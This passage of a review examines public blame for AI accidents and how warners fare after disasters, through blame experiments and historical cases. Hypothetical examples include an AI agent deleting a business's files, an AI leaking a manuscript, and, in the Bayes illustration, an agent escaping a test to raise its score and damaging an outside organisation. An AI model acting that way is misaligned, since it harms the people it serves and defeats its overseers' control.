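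Participants blamed the two developers similarly, even though they thought the one that ignored its test results was better able to foresee the harm, rating it 81 for foreseeability against 62 for the one that had tested too little. But only in its story was the user a criminal, who may have drawn some of the anger that would otherwise have gone to the company. A fair comparison would keep the user the same. If the blame were still similar, a company would gain little by avoiding evaluations to stay ignorant of the danger.

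The experiment did not include a careful developer, so its figures don't show how much less blame a company would receive if it tested thoroughly and acted on the results, as many safety advocates ask companies to do.

Adding the developer also reduced the blame placed on the user. Brown's blame for the vague request was 50 when he and the AI were the only candidates and 36 when the developer was included, although in the story with the developer he had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score barely changed. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and Brown's score fell to 28. These comparisons are between groups recruited at different times, and the evidence for the developer's effect is fairly weak statistically, but Brown's blame fell both times. The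 user seems to be blamed less when there are more candidates. It is unknown whether a developer would also be blamed less if a regulator or an outside evaluator were added.

Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be responsible for what autonomous systems do. The results are good evidence that people will blame a human or a company. But philosophers are partly worried about whether anyone would deserve the blame, which participants' ratings cannot settle.

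### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot take it

A court cannot fine a chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked what people do with the blame they would have given to an AI system once they learn that the law does not allow it. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors, each judging two of four accidents:

- Criminals used AI to clone a woman's voice and stage a fake kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems followed an AI-generated diet that a friend had given him.
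- An editor put an author's unpublished manuscript into an AI system, which leaked it.
- An AI agent deleted a business's files from a shared server.

Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system, and the deployer (the company that offered the system). The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

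In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly 40% of judgments about the manuscript and the deleted files, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, but in only about 10% of judgments about the diet, where the deployer had not. Most jurors never blamed the AI, perhaps because they had been trained to look for a lack of reasonable care, which is an odd standard to apply to software.

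Three jurors in the manuscript case each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The last juror blamed the company less than before, even though the AI's share of the fault had to be reassigned to someone else. The victim would also receive less money, because courts in most American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. If the leak had done $100,000 of damage, the victim could recover $90,000 under the first juror's division of fault and $75,000 under the last juror's.

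Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and its size depends heavily on the benchmark. If the deployer should take on all of the AI's share of the blame, fault leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If jurors may scale up everyone's share, as the second juror did, leakage occurred in 26 of 95, or 27%. The lower figure better describes a change of mind, because the higher one depends on a view of the deployer's duties that many jurors may not share. Some of the movement may also be ordinary second thoughts, since no comparison group answered the same question twice.

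The jurors' reasoning mostly followed the path model. When a juror's yes-or-no answers about the model's steps ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would receive similar shares.

A last round tested whether jurors would distort the facts to reach a result they wanted. Some learned of rules with sharp cut-offs, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned of no such rule. But some of the jurors who crossed one behaved much as Mark Alicke would expect. One cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same explanation as before. Another raised the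 deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award, after assuming that the company had given assurances the scenario doesn't mention.

### Changing how people talk about AI

If people blame an AI because they think of it as a kind of person, journalists and companies could affect blame by choosing different verbs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants read articles about AI in one of two wordings. For example, one described how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) for the harm in a series of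 short stories.

The user was ranked most responsible, with an average rank of about 1.8, followed by the developer at about 2 and the AI at about 2.2. Human-like wording made no meaningful difference to the ranking when the researchers pooled the articles on language models and recommendation systems.

The ranking depends heavily on the stories. In several of them the user spreads misinformation on purpose or fails to check the AI's work, and none mentions a developer that skipped its tests. The ranking therefore doesn't contradict the high scores for developers that Carro and Lagnado found. People seem to assign blame according to what each party did, rather than in a fixed order.

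Hou and colleagues also gave 97 participants a packet of warnings, including a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and a newspaper interview with Geoffrey Hinton. Afterward, participants had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their ranking of users and developers hardly changed. The data were about five times as likely if the packet had no effect on the user's rank as if it had one, and about three times as likely for the developer's rank. Advocates may therefore alarm people without persuading them that developers are responsible. However, the study tested only one reading session, and the stories used after the packet differed from those used before it.

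### Regulators and advocates

Two older studies of cars let participants blame the government, which none of the three AI experiments did. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020) asked 396 people to divide responsibility for crashes among the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, participants put little blame on the user and a great deal on the manufacturer and government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019) gave undergraduates a similar list with the programmer added, and 37.4% of them still blamed the driver of a fully automated car.

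Many people would probably blame regulators for an AI accident if someone mentioned them. It is harder to say how much, because people may expect less of the government in a field where it has few rules than in road safety, which has been its responsibility for generations.

None of these experiments let participants blame safety advocates, so they don't show how often people would. The closest comparisons are with people in other roles. An evaluator who worked alongside a system and failed to stop it might get some blame, as the drivers in the TU Delft experiment did despite their limited ability to react. The path model's prediction that a protest group would escape blame is also untested, because no experiment included such a group as an option.

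The main limit of all this research is that participants judged short, mostly invented stories with undisputed facts, and chose from culprits the researchers had picked. After a real disaster, companies and politicians will argue about the facts and suggest culprits of their own. The participants also had nothing to lose, whereas opinion polls sometimes include people worried about their own jobs or safety.

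### An experiment that includes advocates

The invented hospital outage could serve as the scenario, with a government agency that could have inspected the test but did not. The researchers would assign people at random to one of four versions:

1. No advocate appears in the story.
2. A protest group had publicly warned of accidents like this one.
3. An outside evaluator had seen the danger and told only the developer.
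4. The evaluator had told the agency too, and the agency did nothing.

Participants would first say in their own words who, if anyone, was to blame, because seeing a list first would suggest answers. They would then rate from 0 to 100 how much they blamed the developer, the agency, the hospital, campaign groups, outside evaluators and a plainly innocent party, such as the hospital's caterer. The caterer's score would show how much blame people assign to a party merely because it is listed. Half of the participants, again chosen at random, would also rate the AI, which would supply the comparison group that Nguyen and colleagues lacked.

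Ratings in the bank experiments typically varied by around 30 points from person to person. Detecting an average difference of 6 points between two versions would take about 400 people per version, or 1,600 for four versions. An online survey could recruit that many.

If the protest group scored no higher than the caterer, people would not be blaming it for its warning. The developer's score would show whether a company escapes some blame once an evaluator enters the story, as Henry Brown did when the developer entered his. If so, advocates who agree to test AI systems would be shielding the companies they test from some of the blame. A follow-up could show half the participants a senator's speech accusing the protest group. If the group's blame rose only among those participants, advocates would have more to fear from accusers than from the public's own reasoning.

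## Experiments on how people judge those who gave the warning

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how people judge safety advocates comes from studies of others in similar positions, such as weather forecasters and people who deliver bad news. Some of these studies measure whether people like the warner, others whether people heed the next warning or reward whoever acted on the last one. An advocate could do well on one measure and badly on another.

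### Disliking the messenger

John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments to test whether people dislike those who bring them bad news. In the first, a messenger told participants the result of a random drawing, and those who got bad news found the messenger relatively unlikeable. In another, the news was a skin biopsy result, according to Ladders' *This study just proved how true this old and popular saying really*. Earlier research had shown that people dislike those who criticise them, but critics may be unfair. These messengers, as The Psychologist points out, had no control over the news. Participants did not show the same dislike for bystanders.

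John and colleagues think people dislike the bearer of bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. Bad news strengthened that desire, and when the researchers strengthened it directly, participants disliked the messenger more. They also disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Participants who disliked the messenger tended to believe that the messenger had bad motives, and they disliked the messenger less when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well. An apology or expression of sympathy was not enough, according to jdt's blog post *The Bearer of Bad News*.

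These messengers had not predicted anything, so it is unclear how far the result applies to people who had. An advocate delivers her bad news before the event, when few people expect it, so people may dislike her most then. After a disaster, journalists and companies usually break the news, so she is closer to a bystander than a messenger. If people dislike messengers because they want an explanation, they should have less reason to dislike an advocate once investigators provide a real one.

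The finding about motives probably applies best. An advocate whose warning comes true may gain attention, donations or a law she wanted, while someone who reads out the result of a drawing gains nothing. Amodei has a more obvious financial interest. A protest group with no money at stake should find it easier to show that it means well, although people may still suspect that it hoped to be proved right.

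Disliking someone is also different from blaming her, though in Alicke's model the first can lead to the second.

### People who feel judged

Warnings about AI often criticise the people who build, fund or use it, at least by implication. Do-gooder derogation is psychologists' term for the tendency to put down people whose moral choices make others feel judged. Minson and Monin (2011) studied it in *Do-Gooder Derogation* by asking meat-eaters about vegetarians.

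In the first study, 47 meat-eating students wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% of them gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated the morality of vegetarians and meat-eaters from −3 to +3. They rated vegetarians only 0.32 points higher than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points higher. Students who expected a larger gap tended to write more negative words (a correlation of −0.52).

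The second study tested whether feeling judged causes the hostility. The researchers asked 255 meat-eating students to rate vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, using a seven-point scale where higher scores are worse. A randomly chosen group first answered four questions about their own morality and how vegetarians would see it. This group gave vegetarians an average of 3.79, compared with 3.62 from the others. The difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it appeared even though no vegetarian had criticised anyone. In a follow-up, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to judge them more harshly than they did, predicting an average morality rating of −1.14 when vegetarians gave them −0.33.

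Someone who uses a chatbot every day may similarly hear a warning about AI as an accusation, even if the advocate meant to criticise only the developers. The advocate's choice of argument could make this more or less likely. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019), a conference poster, reported that people felt more judged by a vegan who argued that eating animals is wrong in itself (a deontological reason) than by one who cited consequences, and rated the first vegan lower. An advocate who calls building AI shameful may therefore attract more resentment than one who describes how an accident could happen.

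People's judgments also depend on what they themselves have already done. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which participants picked a culprit from a set of burglary suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only Black man. People who had only observed preferred someone who refused to choose and called the task offensive, but people who had already accused the Black suspect disliked the person who refused. After an AI accident, the general public might similarly admire an engineer who had resigned in protest, while colleagues who stayed and lawmakers who voted against safety rules might resent him.

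Unexpectedly, students who thought about being judged before they rated vegetarians later defended meat-eating slightly less than students who rated vegetarians first. Minson and Monin speculate that people who have disparaged a critic feel less need to reject the criticism. If this holds for AI, the public could come to support advocates' policies while still disliking the advocates.

### Hindsight

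Even people who do not resent someone for giving a warning may give her little credit for it, because events look more predictable after they have happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who were told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

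Hindsight bias should reduce the credit an advocate gets, since a warning seems less impressive if everyone thinks they saw the event coming. It should also increase blame for a developer, who then appears to have ignored an obvious danger. The outside evaluator in the hospital example could get no credit for noticing the danger and more blame for keeping quiet about it.

A dated, written forecast proves that an advocate expected the event, but not that other people didn't, so she would do better to have sceptics write down their own estimates at the same time.

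### False alarms

Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, with no tornado at the predicted place and time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

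Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect when they surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. In two of their four surveys, people estimated the local false alarm rate at 39% on average, but the actual rate for their counties was about 87%. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual rates, which did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44% also expected to be more critical of it.

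Deaths are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. An earlier survey cited by Lim and colleagues could explain the conflict. It found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, even though they did not know how common false alarms were. People may therefore respond less to warnings without being able to say why. The false-alarm effect is probably real, but the evidence is mixed, and the effect does not make people ignore warnings altogether.

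Staying quiet is also risky. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how forecasters who issue fewer false alarms also tend to miss more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues cite another study in which missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the National Weather Service. An advocate who warns only when she is nearly certain, to protect her reputation, could still lose it if she fails to warn of a serious accident.

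Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, made the same charge against AI safety advocates at a conference in late 2024. He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Advocates reply that hardly any of them had predicted those systems would do so. The 2023 extinction statement gave no date. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans could arrive within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be called a false alarm before 2043. Advocates also point out that someone can ask for rules on a system without predicting that it will cause a catastrophe.

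This reply is mostly fair, but it has a drawback for advocates. Residents can check a tornado warning because it names a place and a time. A warning without a date cannot turn out to be a false alarm, but the person who gave it will also find it harder to claim success. Some groups have weakened their case by proposing strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in public use. Outsiders can reasonably count such proposals as false alarms, even if the groups meant them as precautions. Amodei took more of a risk with his jobs forecast, which people can check in 2030.

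### Credit for prevention

Voters may also give little credit for precautions that work. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. It found that relief spending, which helps people after a disaster, won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

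Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after allowing for interest and for projects wearing out. These are averages, so an extra dollar might prevent less damage if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

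Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably does not explain the result. The form of the spending mattered more, since relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard about the preparedness projects.

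Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that lack of information may well be the reason. In their national surveys, most Americans supported more spending on prevention even when it meant trade-offs, and they rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Michael Bechtel's research, summarised in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), likewise attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages.

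The two sets of results are compatible. People learn about a prevention policy when they take a survey, but voters may never learn that the government strengthened a flood barrier. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

A senator who funds inspections of AI systems may therefore get credit only if voters hear what the inspectors caught, so advocates have a reason to publicise near misses. After mass layoffs, politicians who send money to people who lost their jobs are likely to get more credit than those who tried to prevent the losses. Healy and Malhotra studied presidents, but campaigners would probably find it even harder to claim credit for prevention.

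### How much an event should raise trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much to trust someone who gave a correct warning. All the figures in this example are invented.

A voter thinks there is a 20% chance that an advocate is right about the danger from AI agents. The advocate warns that within two years an agent will escape from a test and damage an outside organisation. The voter gives this a 60% chance if the advocate is right about the danger and a 15% chance if she is wrong. Within the two years, an agent escapes from a test and damages an outside organisation.

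Imagine 1,000 such situations. The advocate is right in 200 of them, and the event happens in 120 of those. She is wrong in the other 800, and the event happens in 120 of those too. So she is right in half of the situations where the event happens, and the voter's trust should rise from 20% to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

If two years had passed without an escape, the same method would have reduced the voter's trust to about 11%. Some loss of trust after a false alarm is therefore reasonable.

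But if the developer persuades the voter that an ordinary configuration mistake caused the escape, and that the mistake was just as likely whether or not the advocate was right, the chance of an escape if she is wrong rises from 15% to 60%. An escape then happens in 480 of the 800 situations where she is wrong, so she is right in only 120 of the 600 situations where one happens. The voter's trust is back at 20%, even though the advocate predicted the escape correctly and nobody disputes that it happened.

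| What the voter thinks of the rival explanation | Chance of the event if the advocate is right | Chance if she is wrong | Trust after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects it | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Thinks it half likely to be true | 60% | 37.5% | 29% |
| Accepts it | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Accepts one that made the event even likelier | 60% | 90% | 14% |

In the last row, a correct warning leaves the advocate less trusted than before. This could happen if the voter suspected that people on the advocate's side had staged the event, or that a company had exaggerated it as marketing. Hindsight bias can also remove the gain in trust from a correct warning, because a voter who decides that the escape was bound to happen will think it was likely whether or not the advocate was right.

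An advocate can make rival explanations less convincing by predicting details that they don't explain. Suppose she had also said that the agent would escape in order to improve its test score, which a configuration mistake would not explain. This more detailed prediction is less likely to come true, perhaps 30% if she is right about the danger and 5% if she is wrong. If it comes true, the voter's trust in her rises from 20% to 60%. If it doesn't, trust falls only to about 16%, because the prediction would probably have failed even if she were right. But the voter will take this into account only if the advocate said beforehand that the chance was 30%.

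## What happened to people who warned of earlier disasters

Few voters use a formula to decide how far to trust someone whose warning came true, so earlier disasters are a better guide to how voters and their leaders respond. They also show what happened to warners over years, rather than the few minutes an experiment covers. Some warners gained standing after the disaster, others suffered for being right, and a few were accused of causing the disaster themselves.

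### Nuclear critics after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of a reactor. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half of the core melted.

Critics had warned of reactor accidents for years before the one at Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, had argued since 1971 that nobody had properly tested emergency cooling systems. In 1976 three General Electric engineers resigned and told Congress that nuclear power was too dangerous. Nobody could have predicted from these general warnings what would go wrong at Three Mile Island. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, came much closer to predicting it. In February 1978, after a similar valve failure in Ohio, he wrote that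 operators who shut off emergency water too early could expose the core. The company had not passed his advice on to its customers when the accident happened.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it also found, as Physics Today reported, that poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room had contributed, and it held the utility, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for those problems. It thought the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. The GAO, which audits federal agencies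 for Congress, had reported many of the same problems before the accident, so it was also taking some credit for itself.

After the accident, many more people listened to the critics. Tens of thousands marched against nuclear power in Washington that May, and support for new reactors fell in polls. The NRC issued no operating licences for nearly a year and demanded better training and emergency plans. It also hired Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had analysed the same weakness before the accident, to run a new office that studied operating problems.

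The critics still didn't get the halt to construction many of them wanted. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before 1979 because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The accident and the critics therefore caused only part of the industry's decline.

### Born, Rajan and the blame for housing policy

Brooksley Born ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, from 1996 to 1999. In May 1998 her agency published a paper in which it asked whether to regulate privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected in public the same day. Congress then barred her agency from acting on the question for six months, and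 in 2000, after she had left, it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers in August 2005 that bankers were paid in ways that encouraged risks that rarely went wrong but could be disastrous when they did. He added that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of his paper "largely misguided".

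The 2008 crisis was close to what Rajan had described, although he had given no date. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue because of the kind of contract Born had wanted to examine, but she had not predicted a housing crash. She received a Profile in Courage award in 2009, and Congress put most privately traded derivatives under regulation in 2010. Rajan became governor of India's central bank in 2013, but he was already eminent, so the crisis may not explain the appointment.

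Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 and made Born one of its ten members. The commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and of risk management at large firms, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. The six Democrats supported the majority report and the four Republicans dissented. The report vindicated Born, but it carries less weight than an outsider's verdict would because she helped judge a dispute she had taken part in.

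Others blamed government efforts to help poorer people buy homes. They pointed to the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires banks to lend in the neighbourhoods where they take deposits, and to the targets for lower-income lending that the government set for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The commission's majority concluded that the act was not a significant factor, since only 6% of high-cost loans had any connection to it. The majority thought the targets had contributed only marginally.

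Peter Wallison, a Republican commissioner, blamed housing policy in a 93-page dissent. HousingWire reported that he accused the majority of looking only for facts that fitted its assumptions about Wall Street. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, replied that mortgages packaged by private firms without federal involvement made up 13% of outstanding loans but 42% of serious delinquencies. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Wallison's account. The other three Republicans didn't join him and instead cited international and macroeconomic factors in their own dissent, HousingWire reported.

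But Wallison had also warned in 1999 that taxpayers might have to rescue Fannie Mae, and in 2008 they did. In *Fault Lines* (2010), Rajan himself partly blamed politicians for encouraging loans to poorer households. After a large disaster, warners who disagree about its cause can therefore each point to evidence that they were right.

### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

By 2008, neither Born nor Rajan worked for anyone the crisis had embarrassed. Roger Boisjoly, whose warning was the most exact of those compared here, was less fortunate. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets.

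Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and hot gas had burned past one on the shuttle's second flight. Six months before Challenger's last launch, according to Michigan Public (2026), Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if Thiokol did not fix the problem. On 27 January 1986, he and his colleagues argued against launching the next morning because cold would stiffen the rings. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

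The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the way engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the rings "normalization of deviance." Each safe return made the damage seem less dangerous, much as a false alarm makes the next warning seem less credible.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It blamed Thiokol for the faulty joint and NASA for a flawed decision to launch. Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who managed Thiokol's booster project, both testified about the engineers' objections. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly recalled having about two hours to prepare alone for a hearing, while the company's publications department made professional slides for the managers.

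After the men testified, McDonald lost control of the project and Boisjoly was "put on the sideline", according to *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, a May 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. Thiokol said it was only reorganising, but Rogers concluded that the company had punished them.

Their careers then diverged. Members of Congress threatened Thiokol's government contracts, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Thiokol pushed Boisjoly aside for repeating his warning, and he went on sick leave and then left the company. He received a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1988 and spent his last years lecturing on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*. The government accepted his warning about the joints, and NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months until they had safer ones.

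### Van Heerden and the New Orleans levees

Ivor van Heerden, a geologist and deputy director of the Hurricane Center at Louisiana State University (LSU), had led research since 2002 on what a major hurricane would do to New Orleans. As Hurricane Katrina approached in August 2005, his colleagues' computer models of the flooding led newspapers to urge people to leave the city. The university was so pleased with the publicity that it gave him an LSU cap, T-shirt and tie to wear on television.

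Van Heerden got into trouble for his account of the cause. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed and built the flood defences, said that the storm was stronger than they were meant to withstand and that water had poured over the top. But van Heerden's team found lines of debris below the tops of some levees, and behind some walls it found none of the trenches that overflowing water should have dug. On 21 September he told *The Washington Post* that the flood came from a "catastrophic structural failure". The Corps did not accept responsibility until nearly a year after the storm.

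*Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a 2011 investigation by the American Association of University Professors, describes how LSU responded to van Heerden. An administrator wrote that they must "have him change his story". In November 2005 two vice chancellors met him and, according to his record, said his interviews were hurting LSU's chances of federal money. The university also questioned his credentials because he was not an engineer, although engineers on his team had reached the same conclusions. The Corps also had defenders online. In one six-week period, more than 700 comments on a New Orleans news site, supposedly from ordinary residents, were traced to computers in the Corps's offices.

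In April 2009 a dean told van Heerden that his next one-year contract would be his last. LSU officials testified that they needed to save money, and a judge found their reasons credible even though he thought they plainly disliked van Heerden. The AAUP did not believe them and concluded that the decision was "to a significant extent" retaliation. The university's emails support that conclusion, even though the AAUP exists to defend professors and some of van Heerden's colleagues had complained for years that he published too little in engineering journals. Officials had discussed getting rid of him long before they mentioned budgets.

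The AAUP censured LSU in 2012. Fox News reported that Van Heerden had called the AAUP's findings "vindication for myself", but a column in The Lens (2013) described him as jobless and living in a trailer beside a house he was trying to sell. LSU settled his lawsuit in February 2013 and paid him $435,000, according to FIRE, a free-speech group. He had won the argument about the levees, and Congress spent more than $14 billion on better flood defences for New Orleans, but he did not get his job back.

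### Party labels and job titles

According to the AAUP, many people in Louisiana saw criticism of the Corps as an attack on the Republican administration in Washington. Van Heerden had also advised the state's Democratic governor. Some listeners therefore saw him as partisan, regardless of the evidence from the levees.

In an experiment published in 2008 as *Attributing Blame*, Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo tested how much officials' parties and job titles affect who gets blamed. They surveyed 397 American adults in May 2006, according to START, a research consortium on terrorism. Participants ranked seven public officials by how much they deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, some saw both, and some saw neither.

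Participants who saw party labels tended to blame officials of the other party. Job titles reduced this tendency because participants then paid more attention to each official's duties. A follow-up article, *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008), reported that job titles moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction.

The effect of the labels fits Alicke's view that people start from whom they dislike, and the effect of the titles fits the path model. People seem to do some of both, depending on what they are told. Because participants had to rank the officials, blaming one more meant blaming another less, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's total anger changed.

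None of the seven officials was an outsider who gave warnings. Still, the result suggests that safety advocates have reason to avoid a party label and to tell people which official or company had the power to prevent a harm. Someone who wanted to blame advocates would tie them to a party and leave out who was in charge.

### Pandemic researchers after Covid-19

EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that looked for animal viruses capable of infecting people, had warned for years that a bat coronavirus could start a pandemic. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it a grant to study that risk, which it shared with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. When a coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the location made people suspicious of EcoHealth's research as well as impressed by its warning.

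On 17 January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The group had dismissed Daszak eleven days earlier. A senator who welcomed the decision said Daszak had funded dangerous research in Wuhan and that "we know how it all turned out", according to the Office of Senator Kennedy.

The department's own reasons were much narrower. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) describes an annual report that arrived nearly two years late and an experiment that may have produced a virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. EcoHealth had to report such a result immediately. It disputed this reading of the experiment, but NIH experts rejected its explanation, and the Wuhan institute never handed over the notebooks that might have settled the matter. These are good reasons to doubt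 that EcoHealth managed its grant properly, but they don't show that it caused the pandemic.

Several facts do make that larger accusation worth investigating:

- The Wuhan institute held a large collection of bat coronaviruses.
- In 2018 EcoHealth and its partners, including Wuhan scientists, asked a Pentagon agency to fund work that included adding a feature called a furin cleavage site to such viruses. The virus that causes Covid-19 has one, and its closest known relatives do not. The agency refused, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead.
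- In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence.

The evidence for a natural origin is at least as strong. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at, visited or lived near a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and researchers found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same part of the market. The NIH said that the viruses studied under EcoHealth's grant were too genetically different to have become the one that causes Covid-19. In June 2025, an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld information.

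The evidence therefore falls well short of proving that EcoHealth caused the pandemic. There are solid grounds for criticising how it supervised the work, and even a report by Democratic congressional staff, whose title said that EcoHealth did not cause the pandemic, accused it of "questionable professional conduct". Daszak also helped organise a February 2020 letter in *The Lancet* that condemned talk of an unnatural origin and did not at first mention his ties to the Wuhan laboratory. A 2023 government audit faulted both the NIH and EcoHealth for poor monitoring, but only EcoHealth lost its funding.

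Researchers who never handled the virus also faced accusations. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise about an invented coronavirus pandemic, and within months people online claimed this proved someone had planned the real one. The accusation had no basis, and no government acted on it. EcoHealth was far more exposed to blame because it had worked with the hazard it warned about. Outside evaluators of AI also work with the hazard they warn about, and some of them have also been investigated.

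### Environmentalists and Australia's 2019–20 bushfires

Australia's 2019–20 fires burned more than 24 million hectares, killed 33 people and destroyed over 3,000 homes. In a 2008 government review, the economist Ross Garnaut had forecast longer and more intense fire seasons and said the effect should be directly observable by 2020. In April 2019 Greg Mullins, a former fire commissioner in New South Wales, and 22 other retired emergency chiefs asked to meet the prime minister about the growing danger. The prime minister had not met them when the fires began.

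While the fires were still burning, several politicians blamed environmentalists for obstructing hazard reduction burning, in which crews light small fires in mild weather to remove fuel. The New Daily (2020) reported that Barnaby Joyce, a former deputy prime minister, complained of "green caveats" on such burning. SBS reported that he also suggested two people who had died "most likely" voted for the Greens. RMIT ABC Fact Check lists similar accusations by Senator Pauline Hanson and by John Barilaro, the deputy premier of New South Wales.

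Mullins rejected the claim as a "blame game". He said that hotter, drier weather had prevented controlled burning and that the fires had gone straight through areas that crews had already burned, according to The Daily Advertiser.

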